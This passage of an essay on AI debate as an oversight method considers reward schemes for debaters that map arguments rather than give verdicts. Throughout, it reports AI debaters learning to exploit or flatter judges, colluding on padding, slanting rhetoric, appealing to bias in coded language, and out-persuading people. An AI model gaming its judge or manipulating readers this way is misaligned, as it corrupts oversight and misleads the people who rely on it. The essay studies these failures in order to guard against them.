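and the honest figure is worth 1. Exaggeration pays whenever the opponent would expose it less than one time in three. Raising the fine to 4 points changes the first figure to 2 − 6p, so exaggeration pays only below one time in six. But judges sometimes uphold false accusations, and a debater facing heavy fines would leave out true claims that are hard to defend.

Debaters would also look for points that are easy to win. In the verdict game, a strong debater attacks the claim that matters most to the outcome. Under local verdicts, it might earn just as much by correcting the date of the trial, and Bob's quibbles show that critics do learn to make such corrections. The judge could ignore trivial corrections, but deciding what is trivial can bring values back in. It helps to ask whether a correction weakens the argument the claim belongs to, which the judge can do without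 taking a side. Someone who supports closure because of asthma would want to know that the fall might be 15 per cent instead of 40, but wouldn't care which day the trial began. Limiting each debater to, say, three challenges would also discourage trivial ones.

A judge cannot rule neutrally on some rebuttals. The permit scheme, for example, mixes fact and value, so the judge should rule only on whether permits preserve access. But a judge that leaves everything open would give no training signal. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, debates that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic. They give few details of those trials, so the result is only a reason for caution.

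Predictions are also difficult, because nobody can check what a closure would do before it happens. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece of uncertain evidence, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the debater overstated it. The Yes debater might say that the fall would probably be between 15 and 30 per cent, and the judge would rule on whether the evidence supports that range.

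A poor judge could undermine this training. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct decision about Alice's answer, Bob improved only slowly. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it directly for classifying answers as right or wrong. So Bob had the ability, but the judge may have changed its decisions too rarely or too erratically for Bob to learn from them. Local verdicts on the car debate would depend on judges that change their decisions for good reasons.

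### Scoring a statement against a rival

Irving and colleagues also considered using a new pair of debaters at every step. Each debater makes a statement, and the judge decides which statement is better. A debater that enters at step 7 has no reason to defend a lie that another debater told at step 2.

They note that a statement in the middle of a debate is hard to judge. For example, the remark that few people commute in August seems trivial until the other side relies on a trial held in August.

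For value questions, it would be safer to train debaters by comparing two speeches for the same side. Arnesen and colleagues did roughly this, generating two speeches for one side and working out which did more to raise the judge's final confidence in that side. A developer training debaters to map arguments would instead ask the judge which speech made the more useful true contribution.

Suppose two versions of the No debater reply to the forecast. One says that the city has not bought the electric buses, and the other says that the forecast came from people who hate cars. Six of eight judges prefer the first reply. If a reply's score is its share of the votes minus its rival's share, the first earns +0.5 and the second earns −0.5. Judges with opposite views on closure could vote the same way.

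But the votes depend on the judges' politics when the two statements raise different considerations. If one version of No talks about disabled residents and the other about the freedom to drive, judges will tend to prefer whichever they care about more. If the statement about freedom loses by six votes to two, it loses 0.5 each time, and after enough training the debaters would stop raising the point. The council would then receive a map that reflected the judges' priorities, and could not tell this from the map.

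Limiting each comparison to two versions of the same consideration would avoid the problem, but the score would not reward new considerations. Comparisons are also easy to exploit. When Kenton and colleagues asked their judge to pick the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when it submitted one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and had no critic, so a debate might do better.

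### Rewarding coverage

None of the schemes so far directly rewards a debater for raising a consideration nobody else has mentioned. The obvious remedy is to give a point for each one that the judge accepts as true and relevant. The judge would not have to decide how much it matters.

In the car debate, Yes has two considerations, illness and unfairness to children. No also has two, the isolation of disabled residents and freedom. If each side's score were a plain count of its considerations, either side could raise its score by splitting one consideration into several. Yes could split illness into asthma, heart disease, bronchitis and strokes. No could split isolation into losing access to the hospital, the dentist, friends and church. Each side would then have five considerations. The table compares a plain count with the difference between the two counts.

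| What happens | Plain count (Yes, No) | Difference (Yes, No) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side pads | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Both sides pad and neither objects | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Only Yes pads, and No doesn't object | 5, 2 | +3, −3 |
| Only Yes pads, and No gets the extra points struck out | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Under a plain count, the No debater gains nothing by objecting to the padding, since its own score stays at 2. Both sides do best by padding and not objecting to each other's padding, which would fill the map with near-duplicates. This is a form of the collusion that led Irving and colleagues to reject joint rewards.

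Taking the difference between the two scores makes the debaters compete again. If both sides pad, neither benefits, and either could gain three points by getting the other's padding struck out. Each debater then has a reason to find new considerations and to challenge bad ones.

A debater might still submit weak arguments in the hope that some get through. If the judge adds a point for each argument it accepts and deducts one for each it strikes out, an argument with a chance q of being accepted has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Submitting it therefore helps the debater only if the judge would accept it more than half the time. Deducting a point for each failed challenge would similarly discourage a debater from attacking arguments it knows to be sound. Both rules depend on the judge being right more often than not.

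The difference also doesn't measure how complete the map is. It is 0 whether each debater raises two considerations or ten. A debater gains a point if it thinks of shopkeepers and its opponent doesn't, so each has an incentive to search for more considerations. But two copies of one model may overlook the same ones, leaving the map incomplete.

Some questions have more considerations on one side, and a debater shouldn't lose because it drew the harder side. Debating each question twice, with the sides swapped, would correct for this. Suppose model X argues Yes and finds seven considerations while model Y finds four for No, which gives X +3. They swap, and Y finds six for Yes while X finds four for No, which gives X −2. X finishes with +1 because it found one more consideration than Y in total. Readers of the map shouldn't see these scores, because they could easily mistake a three-point difference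 for a verdict in favor of closure.

Another version has no sides. Irving and colleagues suggest that when there are several lines of evidence, one debater could summarise them and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They doubt that this always works when evidence combines in complicated ways. A map doesn't combine the evidence, so the method suits it better. One debater would propose a complete map of the car question, and the other would gain a point for each false claim it exposed or missing consideration it supplied. If the challenger found one false claim and two omissions, the proposer would score −3. The debaters would then swap roles on the same question, and the one that lost fewer points as proposer would be the better mapmaker.

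### Measuring coverage against a list

A developer could find omissions by comparing the map with a list of views prepared in advance, instead of relying on an opponent to find them. The goal resembles Overton pluralism, which means presenting the whole range of reasonable views on a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable in public discussion. Researchers could build a benchmark for it by asking people with different views whether an answer represents theirs, and counting how many views are represented.

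*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality, each with a written list of points of view. For each question, GPT-4 extracted the points of view from three to five web documents and expanded each into a short explanation. Three people checked the explanations and removed 767, leaving 10,873, an average of 3.7 per question.

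Perspective Diversity measures coverage indirectly. A small language model is given the answer being tested, and the score reflects how hard it is for the model to predict each explanation on the list. An explanation is easier to predict if the answer already contains it, so lower scores are better. A separate measure, Dispute Awareness, records whether the answer acknowledges that the question is debatable.

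To validate the coverage measure, Xu and colleagues had people compare five models' answers to 100 questions, telling them to prefer answers that covered many angles and supported them with evidence. The measure's rankings had a correlation of 0.825 with people's rankings, compared with 0.706 for a method that asked GPT-4o to grade the answers. Because people were told what to prefer, the result shows that the measure tracks coverage, but not that readers found the answers helpful.

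As a reward for training, the measure has several weaknesses:

- It favours long answers, or at least seems to. Among the 12 models tested, the best was GPT-4o, with a score of 3.07 and answers averaging 434 tokens (short pieces of text). The worst was the smallest Qwen2 model, with a score of 6.56 and an average of 72 tokens. Better models may write longer answers for good reasons, but a debater in training would quickly discover that length helps.
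- It is easy to improve without learning anything. Asking GPT-4o mini for a comprehensive answer cut its score from 3.91 to 2.13.
- Views missing from the list earn nothing. One model said that giving animals legal personality could make it harder to manage their populations, which is a reasonable point, but the list did not include it.
- The lists lean towards institutions, since the documents came from web addresses ending in .gov, .edu, .org and a few others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underrepresents marginalised and non-Western views. They also removed views they considered hateful or dangerous.
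- Some entries overlap. Two of the three listed views on birth order say that it has little or no effect on broad personality traits, so an answer can earn credit twice for one idea.

The missing views could damage training. Suppose a list for the car ban contained health, congestion, shops and disabled residents, but omitted freedom. If the score simply counted the listed views an answer mentioned, an answer covering health, disabled residents and freedom would get two out of four. Replacing freedom with congestion would raise the score to three. Over thousands of such rewards, debaters would learn to leave out the views that the compilers had missed.

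Rewarding debaters for acknowledging a dispute would cause a different problem. Every model tested already did so on more than 70% of the questions, and a debater could satisfy the measure with a single sentence. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could exploit the measure to produce models that present settled facts as open debates.

A list is more useful as an occasional check. If two debaters keep scoring 0 against each other, a developer can compare their maps with lists the debaters never train on, to see whether they tie because both maps are thorough or because both leave out arguments.

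### Rewarding fair statement

The last scheme addresses how the debaters word the considerations. Each debater describes the other side's case, and people who hold that view say whether they accept the description.

Suppose the Yes debater describes the case against closure, and eight out of ten opponents of closure accept the description. The No debater describes the case for closure, and five out of ten supporters accept it. If each debater's score is the difference between the two acceptance rates, Yes gets 0.3 and No gets −0.3. Half the supporters might have objected because the No debater wrote that they want to force everyone out of their cars. This scheme rewards a debater for finding the strongest wording of the opposing case that its supporters would recognise, whereas under every other scheme a debater benefits from making that case look weak, or at least loses nothing by it.

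The judges of fairness also hold the relevant values themselves, so nobody has to guess what matters to them. That is an advantage over a judge who must decide whether statement 6 is useful.

Training is most likely to fail by rewarding flattery. Supporters of closure would probably accept an account that included the 40 per cent forecast and left out the electric buses, so No could win their votes by repeating a false claim it had already refuted. An accepted account should therefore earn points only if it also passes the factual checks. Panel members might also reject a fair account to hurt the debater they dislike, although this would be harder if they didn't know who wrote it. A developer could mix in accounts written by real supporters and see how often the panel accepts those.

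People on one side also disagree among themselves. Someone who opposes closure because it would limit disabled access might reject an account of the opposing case that focuses on freedom. A single acceptance rate for each side would favour the larger group, so the developer would have to recruit a panel for each reason as well as each answer, and decide which reasons deserve one.

Human panels are slow and expensive, so a developer would want models to imitate them. Michael warns that a model of people with different needs has to represent their whole range, and may fail on people unlike those it learned from. He also argues that people are often wrong about what they want. A panel can confirm that an account matches its members' current beliefs, even if they would revise those beliefs after reading the other side. Michael suggests helping people reflect, then asking whether they consider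 their new view an improvement. For a map, that might mean asking the panel again after its members have read the whole debate.

Fair statement rewards nothing that a panel doesn't already believe, so it can't replace the search for new considerations.

### Putting the schemes together

A combined score could start with the local verdicts, since the evidence from checkable questions applies most directly to them. Adding the difference in coverage would give debaters a reason to speak, and adding a score for fair statement would discourage caricature. With the invented figures, Yes gets +1 from the local verdicts, 0 from coverage and 0.3 from fair statement, for a total of 1.3, and No gets −1.3. The council could accept those scores and still vote to keep the cars.

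Someone would have to decide how much each part of the score counts. That decision concerns what makes a good debater, so people who disagree about cars might agree on it. The decision would still shape the maps, because a debater that earns most of its points from coverage will spend less effort checking facts.

Researchers could first test such scores on questions with known answers, such as the ones about short stories, before trying value questions. They could train one group of debaters on verdicts about which answer was right, and another only on local verdicts, coverage and fair statement. Readers would then use each group's transcripts to answer the questions. If readers did equally well with both, debaters could learn to be informative without a verdict on the answer, at least where someone can check the answer. If readers did much worse with the second group's transcripts, a developer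 would have little reason to expect debaters trained this way to produce good maps of the car ban.

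## Whether dropping the verdict protects people from manipulation

Suppose the training works and the council receives a map of well-argued considerations about the car ban. One reason for leaving out the verdict was that it might sway the councillors for reasons that have nothing to do with cars. A debate can manipulate people in three ways:

1. The score teaches the debaters whatever pleases the judge, including tricks, and they bring those habits to the council's question.
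2. The judge gives a wrong or biased verdict, and the councillors follow it.
3. The debaters' words persuade the councillors directly, whatever the judge thinks.

A map of the arguments protects people from bad verdicts because it gives them no verdict to follow. It protects them much less from bad habits and persuasive text, and it gives manipulators a few new opportunities.

### Debaters that learn to please the judge

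In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. If a biased judge will change their mind once shown the bias, an honest debater can point it out and help them reach better answers than they would alone. But if a judge gladly accepts anything that confirms a prejudice, debaters learn to appeal to it, and the debates may become even more prejudiced. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for the rest. They call this only an intuition, and warn that even strong judges might fall below the threshold on many questions.

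In Irving and Askell's example of job applications, debate could either reduce racial bias or exploit it. In an experiment they cite, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, and the name on an otherwise identical CV changed the chance of a reply. A debater who argued against a candidate because of an African American-sounding name might seem so plainly racist that some judges would correct their own bias. But a subtler debater could make the same appeal in coded language, which Irving and Askell fear AI systems might learn to do.

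A judge who resents motorists poses the same problem in the car debate. If she rules on the closure, the Yes debater can win by feeding that resentment. If she rules only on whether particular claims and rebuttals hold up, her resentment helps the debater less, but it may still incline her to believe the side she already likes. Weaknesses unrelated to cars, such as being impressed by a long answer, affect both kinds of ruling.

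In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University measured how much such weaknesses matter. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, with three speeches each. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's arguments in one of four slanted styles, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. Each style targeted a known weakness in human judgment, such as mistaking length for quality. There were 68 debates, four plain and 64 slanted, and the slant helped the true accusation as often as the false one.

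Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer. The slanted side gained 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so about 59% of readers would side with the slanted speaker in a debate that would otherwise split them evenly. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, because only a fraction of the participants saw each style.

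The same styles would probably have an effect smaller than 8.6 points in an ordinary debate. Before the experiment, six language models judged every slanted debate. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away, and they regenerated the others. Training a debater on a model judge's scores would select in a similar way, though, because it would reinforce whatever moved that judge. The experiment doesn't show that training would produce these styles, because the researchers told the models to use them. In Google DeepMind's experiments, however, both Alice and Bob picked up tricks that nobody had told them to use.

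The stories also had known solutions, so readers had some evidence to rely on. Rhetoric might matter more on a value question because no fact settles the answer, or less because people have firmer opinions about a car ban than about a fictional theft.

A map should remove part of the slant before the arguments reach the council. For two of the four styles, the researchers kept the planned arguments and evidence the same and changed only how the model expressed them. If a mapmaker reduced each speech to short, single-point claims, the plain and slanted versions ought to produce similar maps. Padding would mostly disappear when the mapmaker merged repeated claims. Faulty reasoning could survive, because the mapmaker might copy the faulty step onto the map as a link.

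Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could do so with the debates Liu and colleagues have published. One group would read the debates, another would read maps of them, and the researchers would compare how much each group's views shifted. If the results varied as much as in the original study, a test with 369 people in each group would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a difference, even if the maps removed the whole shift. A convincing test would need many more people.

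Even a perfect map protects only its readers. During training, the judge reads the speeches themselves, so the debaters still learn to slant them. A developer could instead have the judge score the debaters from the map, so they would get no reward for any style the map leaves out. The debaters would then presumably try to influence the mapmaker, which might be harder if the mapmaker followed fixed rules and a program checked its quotations.

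The other remedy is to improve how judges decide. Liu and colleagues suggest having them assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before reaching a verdict, as some courtroom researchers recommend. Their study offers some support, since participants who wrote about physical evidence in their explanations named the culprit correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about other things, such as motive. But careful readers may both notice physical evidence and solve more mysteries, so telling everyone to look for it might not help as much as the gap suggests.

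Using more judges could also help, according to research by Voudouris and colleagues described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A dishonest debater can exploit judges' systematic errors, and a jury of different kinds of judges might be harder to exploit. The same paper tested panels of three to seven judges. Groups of people who combined their answers by weighted voting went from 45.8% correct before reading debates to 65.3% after. Panels of language models did not improve significantly at any size. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In mixed panels, they gave way more often when they were wrong.

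That is discouraging for training, where models do most of the judging. Single model judges also had mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Readers who follow a wrong verdict

To reduce over-reliance, Miller proposed giving people evidence instead of a recommendation. The closest test to what a council would need is in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. A simple statistical model also predicted the price and calculated how strongly each fact counted for or against it.

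There were three groups of participants. The first saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. The second saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right | Brier score |
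|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

The first column of percentages measures over-reliance, and the second measures under-reliance, or rejecting good advice. The Brier score measures whether people were confident when they were right and doubtful when they were wrong. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave their answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Someone who was 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than all three groups. The groups did badly at least partly because the researchers had picked so many houses that the model got wrong.

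Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about 20 points, whether people saw evidence for one price or for all three. Showing evidence for all three also reduced under-reliance. People who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported often ignored it, and so lost the benefit when the model was right. Comparing all three prices let them recover most of that benefit. This favours mapping both sides over listing arguments that lead to one unstated answer.

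But 53% is still high, since someone choosing among three prices at random would match the model's wrong answer about a third of the time. The participants matched it this often without seeing it because the evidence came from the same model and contained the same mistakes.

Le and colleagues saw this most clearly in a second experiment, in which 95 people explained their answers. For one house, everything the model calculated favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the true price was high. This was one house out of 12, and only 31 people were in the group that saw evidence on all the prices, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. But it shows that people can all make the same mistake even when nobody gives them a verdict. If the only argument on a council's map about air quality is the inflated forecast, the councillors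 may all believe it for the same reason.

Whether hiding the answer is worth the extra under-reliance depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose the model in this experiment had been wrong about 10 houses in 100, and people had relied on it at the same rates. With a prediction, they would have accepted about 7 wrong answers and rejected about 16 right ones, for 23 mistakes. With evidence on all three prices, they would have accepted about 5 wrong answers and rejected about 22 right ones, for 27 mistakes. Showing the evidence instead leads to fewer mistakes only if the model is wrong at least a quarter of the time. People would probably trust a more accurate model more, though, which would change both sets of figures.

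A supporter of verdicts can use that arithmetic for house prices, but not for the car ban, where nobody can find out how often the adviser is right.

A later experiment had less encouraging results for showing people evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Some participants had help from a statistical model. The groups included one with no help, one that saw only the model's estimate, and one that had to click to see the evidence.

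| What people saw | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate only | 0.173 |
| All the evidence, but no estimate | 0.185 |
| No help | 0.200 |
| The estimate and all the evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People who saw evidence without an estimate did slightly better than people who saw both, which is the closest comparison to a map without and with a verdict. The model was also barely better than unaided people, so no form of help from it was likely to make much difference.

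When participants described how they had decided, those without help mentioned about three of the strangers' characteristics on average, while those given evidence but no estimate mentioned fewer than two. The second group may have left some of their thinking to the model even though it never gave them an answer. A councillor could do the same with a map by reading its claims and not asking what else might matter.

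The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start and used a question with no exact answer, since a "medium price" depends partly on what one counts as medium. The German participants had more facts to consider and fewer practice questions. Earlier studies reviewed in the German paper also had mixed results. In one, people learned more and decided better when they saw an explanation without a recommendation, while in another they did best with both.

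None of this research used debates. There seems to be no published experiment in which people read the same AI debates with and without a verdict, which would test most directly whether to omit it. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, even on value questions. Researchers could give three groups the same transcript of the car debate, adding a verdict for closure in one group and a verdict against it in another. They would choose these verdicts arbitrarily, so that the verdicts contained no information. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 50 vote for closure after reading the transcript alone, 58 after a verdict for closure and 44 after a verdict against it. Changing the verdict would have moved support by 14 points, and the researchers could measure this without knowing whether the closure is a good idea. Repeating the experiment with maps would show whether a verdict printed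 above a map does less harm than one at the end of a transcript. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the verdicts were arbitrary.

### Text that persuades without a verdict

Without a verdict, people still read AI-written arguments, which can be very persuasive. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were better at changing people's attitudes than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In a further experiment against the same firm, the AI systems were also better at getting people to give money to charity.

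Those were conversations, in which the system could respond to what each person said. A map is the same for every reader, so it is probably less persuasive. But the advantage in changing attitudes was associated with conversations that were dense with information, and maps are very dense. The map of the car debate contains 19 claims and almost nothing else. A reader who can't check most of them may still come away feeling well informed.

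The obvious safeguard is to present both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found good evidence that this helps on disputed facts. Half of its 68 participants accepted mainstream science about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. They judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, first unaided and then with help from AI. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Participants could ask questions in both.

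Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Those who accepted mainstream science benefited most from debate. They started with the right answer and ended with the wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. For sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was small enough to be due to chance. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335.

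One-sided text can be very persuasive. In 140 sessions, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer to a participant who had started with the right one. Only about half of these participants still gave the right answer at the end.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar result with a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and each participant read one debate or talked to one adviser. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not rise after talking to an adviser.

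Older experiments were less favourable to debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* gave people short arguments for two answers to a question about a text, and they were most accurate when they saw no arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged correctly 84% of the time when humans debated and 74% of the time when a single human argued. When AI systems argued instead, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for a single AI, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference. The AI debaters quoted much less evidence from the text than the humans did and often repeated themselves. Better debaters may therefore explain much of the later gains.

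Rahman and colleagues' experiment supports showing people both sides and then asking them to decide, which is also what the council would do with its map. The result is sometimes treated as evidence against a map because the debates ended with a judgment, but the participants made that judgment themselves, and no AI system told them who had won. The experiment doesn't show what displaying a verdict would add, and it covers only claims that scientists had already checked.

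Rahman and colleagues required a final answer, a confidence rating and a written reason. People who expect to decide and explain why probably read more carefully than people browsing a map, although these experiments didn't compare the two. A council could get the same benefit by having each councillor write down a provisional view, and the strongest claim against it, before the vote.

Mapping could also take away the help these participants got from seeing whether an opponent had an answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that a claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it, even if the debater gives little evidence. The map of the car debate keeps some of this by marking claims "unanswered", but it can't show how evasive a reply was.

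A reader of a finished map can't ask the debaters questions, so a misunderstanding may go uncorrected. Irving and Askell ran an informal debate between experts in computer science in which a layperson helped to prepare the transcript. The layperson misunderstood the question and ended up believing the lying debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In their next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests letting councillors question the debaters and adding the answers to the map.

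### How a map can mislead

A debater or mapmaker can manipulate people without putting anything false on a map, most simply by leaving something out. If nobody mentions disabled residents in the car debate, the map won't show that they are missing. The omission may also be innocent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that when human judges picked the wrong answer after a debate, it was mostly because the debater who was right performed poorly, mainly in choosing quotations, so the judge never saw the winning evidence in the text.

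Omissions are easier to miss on a map than in a debate, because people expect a debater to leave out whatever doesn't help, while a diagram with both sides on it looks complete. A mapmaker could show the limits by listing the groups the debaters considered and the branches the system closed to save time. A shopkeeper whose group was missing from the list would then know to object. Closing a branch is also a judgment about what matters, even if no one writes down a verdict.

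Wording can mislead in a similar way. Statement 6 says people would lose "the freedom to drive to a public place without asking leave". The mapmaker could instead write that "drivers who do not qualify for a permit would have to park outside the centre". Both describe the same rule, but a reader would probably give the first more weight. Having each debater approve the map of its own case protects debaters from hostile paraphrase, but it also lets them choose the most flattering words.

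A developer could test for this before the council sees the map. Half of a test panel would read one wording and half the other, with everything else the same, and then say how they would vote. If 55 of 100 people support closure with the first wording and 67 of 100 with the second, the wording accounts for a good part of the result. The mapmaker could then show both versions or look for a third that the two debaters accept. Testing every claim this way would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with the claims about values, because nobody can check their wording against a monitor reading.

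Splitting a claim makes one point look like several. At the top level, the car map has two claims for closure and two against. If the mapmaker split the illness claim into three, closure would have four supporting claims, and someone glancing at the map might think it had the stronger case. A scoring rule can remove debaters' incentive to pad their arguments, but it doesn't constrain a mapmaker who splits claims later. Merging the loss of access to the hospital with the loss of visits to friends saves a line but makes the case against closure look thinner. A mapmaker can reduce both effects by grouping related claims under one heading and never printing the number of claims on each side.

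Placement is harder to avoid, because something has to come first. Liu and colleagues found that people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. They also sided with the slanted speaker 67% of the time when that speaker went first and 50% when it went second. These figures may exaggerate the effect of order, because each story kept the same speaking order throughout. The first comparison is therefore between two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier to solve. The gap is still large enough to justify caution, and the car map lists both arguments for closure before either argument against it.

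A program could shuffle the branches for each reader. In a referendum with thousands of voters, this would cancel out most of the effect of the order, but on a council of seven, five members might happen to see the case for closure first. Giving every councillor two copies with opposite orders would be better, if they read both.

How deep a reply sits in the map can also mislead readers. "Permits would help only people who qualify" is three levels below the top claim, so a reader who stops one level earlier would think that permits had dealt with the objection about disabled residents. Software often hides the lower levels until someone clicks. In the German experiment on incomes, 57 of the 91 people who had to click for evidence opened all of it for every stranger. The others skipped some, even though they had only two buttons per question and were paid for accuracy, so readers of a large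 map would probably skip more. The map could show the last reply in each chain next to the claim it affects, so that readers see each objection together with its answer and any rebuttal.

Readers often fail to notice manipulation. Of the people who read a slanted debate, only 30% could say afterwards which side it favoured, and 11% could name the style. Those who identified the favoured side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the slant may help people resist it. But the researchers asked about bias only after participants had chosen a culprit, and people who had already rejected a speaker might be quicker to call that speaker biased.

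If noticing does help, a map should make it easy to see who is speaking. In a transcript, every sentence obviously comes from someone who wants to win, but on a map a reader may take the same sentence for the mapmaker's neutral finding. Liu and colleagues doubt that showing people competing arguments would necessarily make AI text less able to mislead them, and a map that hid which claims came from opposing debaters would remove one of the few warnings readers have. The car map labels each claim with its statement number, so the councillors can look up who said it and what the other debater replied. Printing the debater's name beside each claim would save them from having to look up the speaker.

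## Whether reasons can be listed without being weighed

The car map gives each consideration its own line and marks it as a reason for or against closing the centre. The councillors then decide how much each one matters. This works only if a consideration keeps the same importance when combined with others, and if the mapmaker can tell which side it supports. Some moral philosophers doubt both assumptions.

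### Reasons that don't add up

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels compared two invented men, each of whom sets out to drown his innocent cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that the two seem equally bad, although one killed and the other only let someone die. Rachels concluded that this difference can't matter in euthanasia either.

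Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to arguments of this kind. They assume that each factor has a separate effect on whether an act is right, and that the verdict is "the net balance or sum" of those effects (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Kagan points out that another pair of cases could differ in the same single respect and give the opposite result. For example, one doctor might let a patient die to save enough medicine for five others, while a second doctor kills a patient to make medicine for five. Most people think the second doctor did something far worse. If one pair of cases could settle whether killing is worse than letting die, the two pairs would prove contradictory answers.

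Kagan also asks why anyone should add the factors instead of, say, multiplying them. The choice affects the car map, which lists two reasons for closure: fewer residents would fall ill, and children would escape a harm they did nothing to cause. Suppose a councillor gives the health benefit 2 points for every 5-percentage-point fall in pollution. She could add 3 points for the children's innocence, or multiply the health points by 1.5.

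| Fall in pollution | Health alone | Innocence adds 3 | Innocence multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| 15 per cent | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The two methods agree at 15 per cent, so she couldn't tell from that case which one she was using. The last row shows that adding must be wrong here, because it gives the closure 3 points for protecting children from harm even though it prevents none. The children's innocence makes their illness count for more, so their innocence belongs under the health claim. The car map lists it separately, so a reader who crossed out the health claim would still see what looks like an independent reason.

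One reply is that this only reflects how people divide up the case. Brown notes that people can divide the same thing into parts in some ways that add up and others that don't. He argues that whether values add up matters only for parts that can exist independently, such as the parts of a table, and not for propositions. The claims on a map are propositions, so on this view a councillor could probably always find a value for each claim that gave the right total. But she would have to judge the whole case first to find those values, so they wouldn't help her decide.

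### Why addition matters to debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues saw a similar problem with debates in which one debater summarises the evidence and the other challenges one part of the summary. They wrote that this "works perfectly" when the considerations combine by "a simple operation like addition", but may not give the right outcome in general.

Addition helps because a wrong total must contain at least one wrong item, which the challenger can point out, but this holds only if the size of each loss doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a resident can reach the hospital by car or by bus. Losing either one alone is a loss of 1 point, because she could still use the other. If the city closes the centre to cars and cancels her bus route in the same year, she can't reach the hospital at all, which is a loss of 10. A debater who adds the two separate losses reports a total of 2, and a challenger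 who checks them one at a time will find no mistake in either.

The challenger could correct the total by adding a third line, "losing both is worse by a further 8". In principle there could be many such lines, since four considerations can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. But most combinations don't matter, and debaters have a motive to find the ones that do. For example, the No debater pointed out in statement 4 that some disabled residents can neither walk in nor use a bus.

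A map of the arguments doesn't combine the considerations into a verdict, so it can't contain a wrong verdict caused by combining them incorrectly. Readers may still combine them incorrectly, since a list of separate reasons encourages them to add the reasons up. The mapmaker can help by giving an important combination its own entry.

### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. He says a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side" (quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral particularism*). This view is called holism about reasons. The opposing view, atomism, holds that a reason counts in the same direction wherever it occurs.

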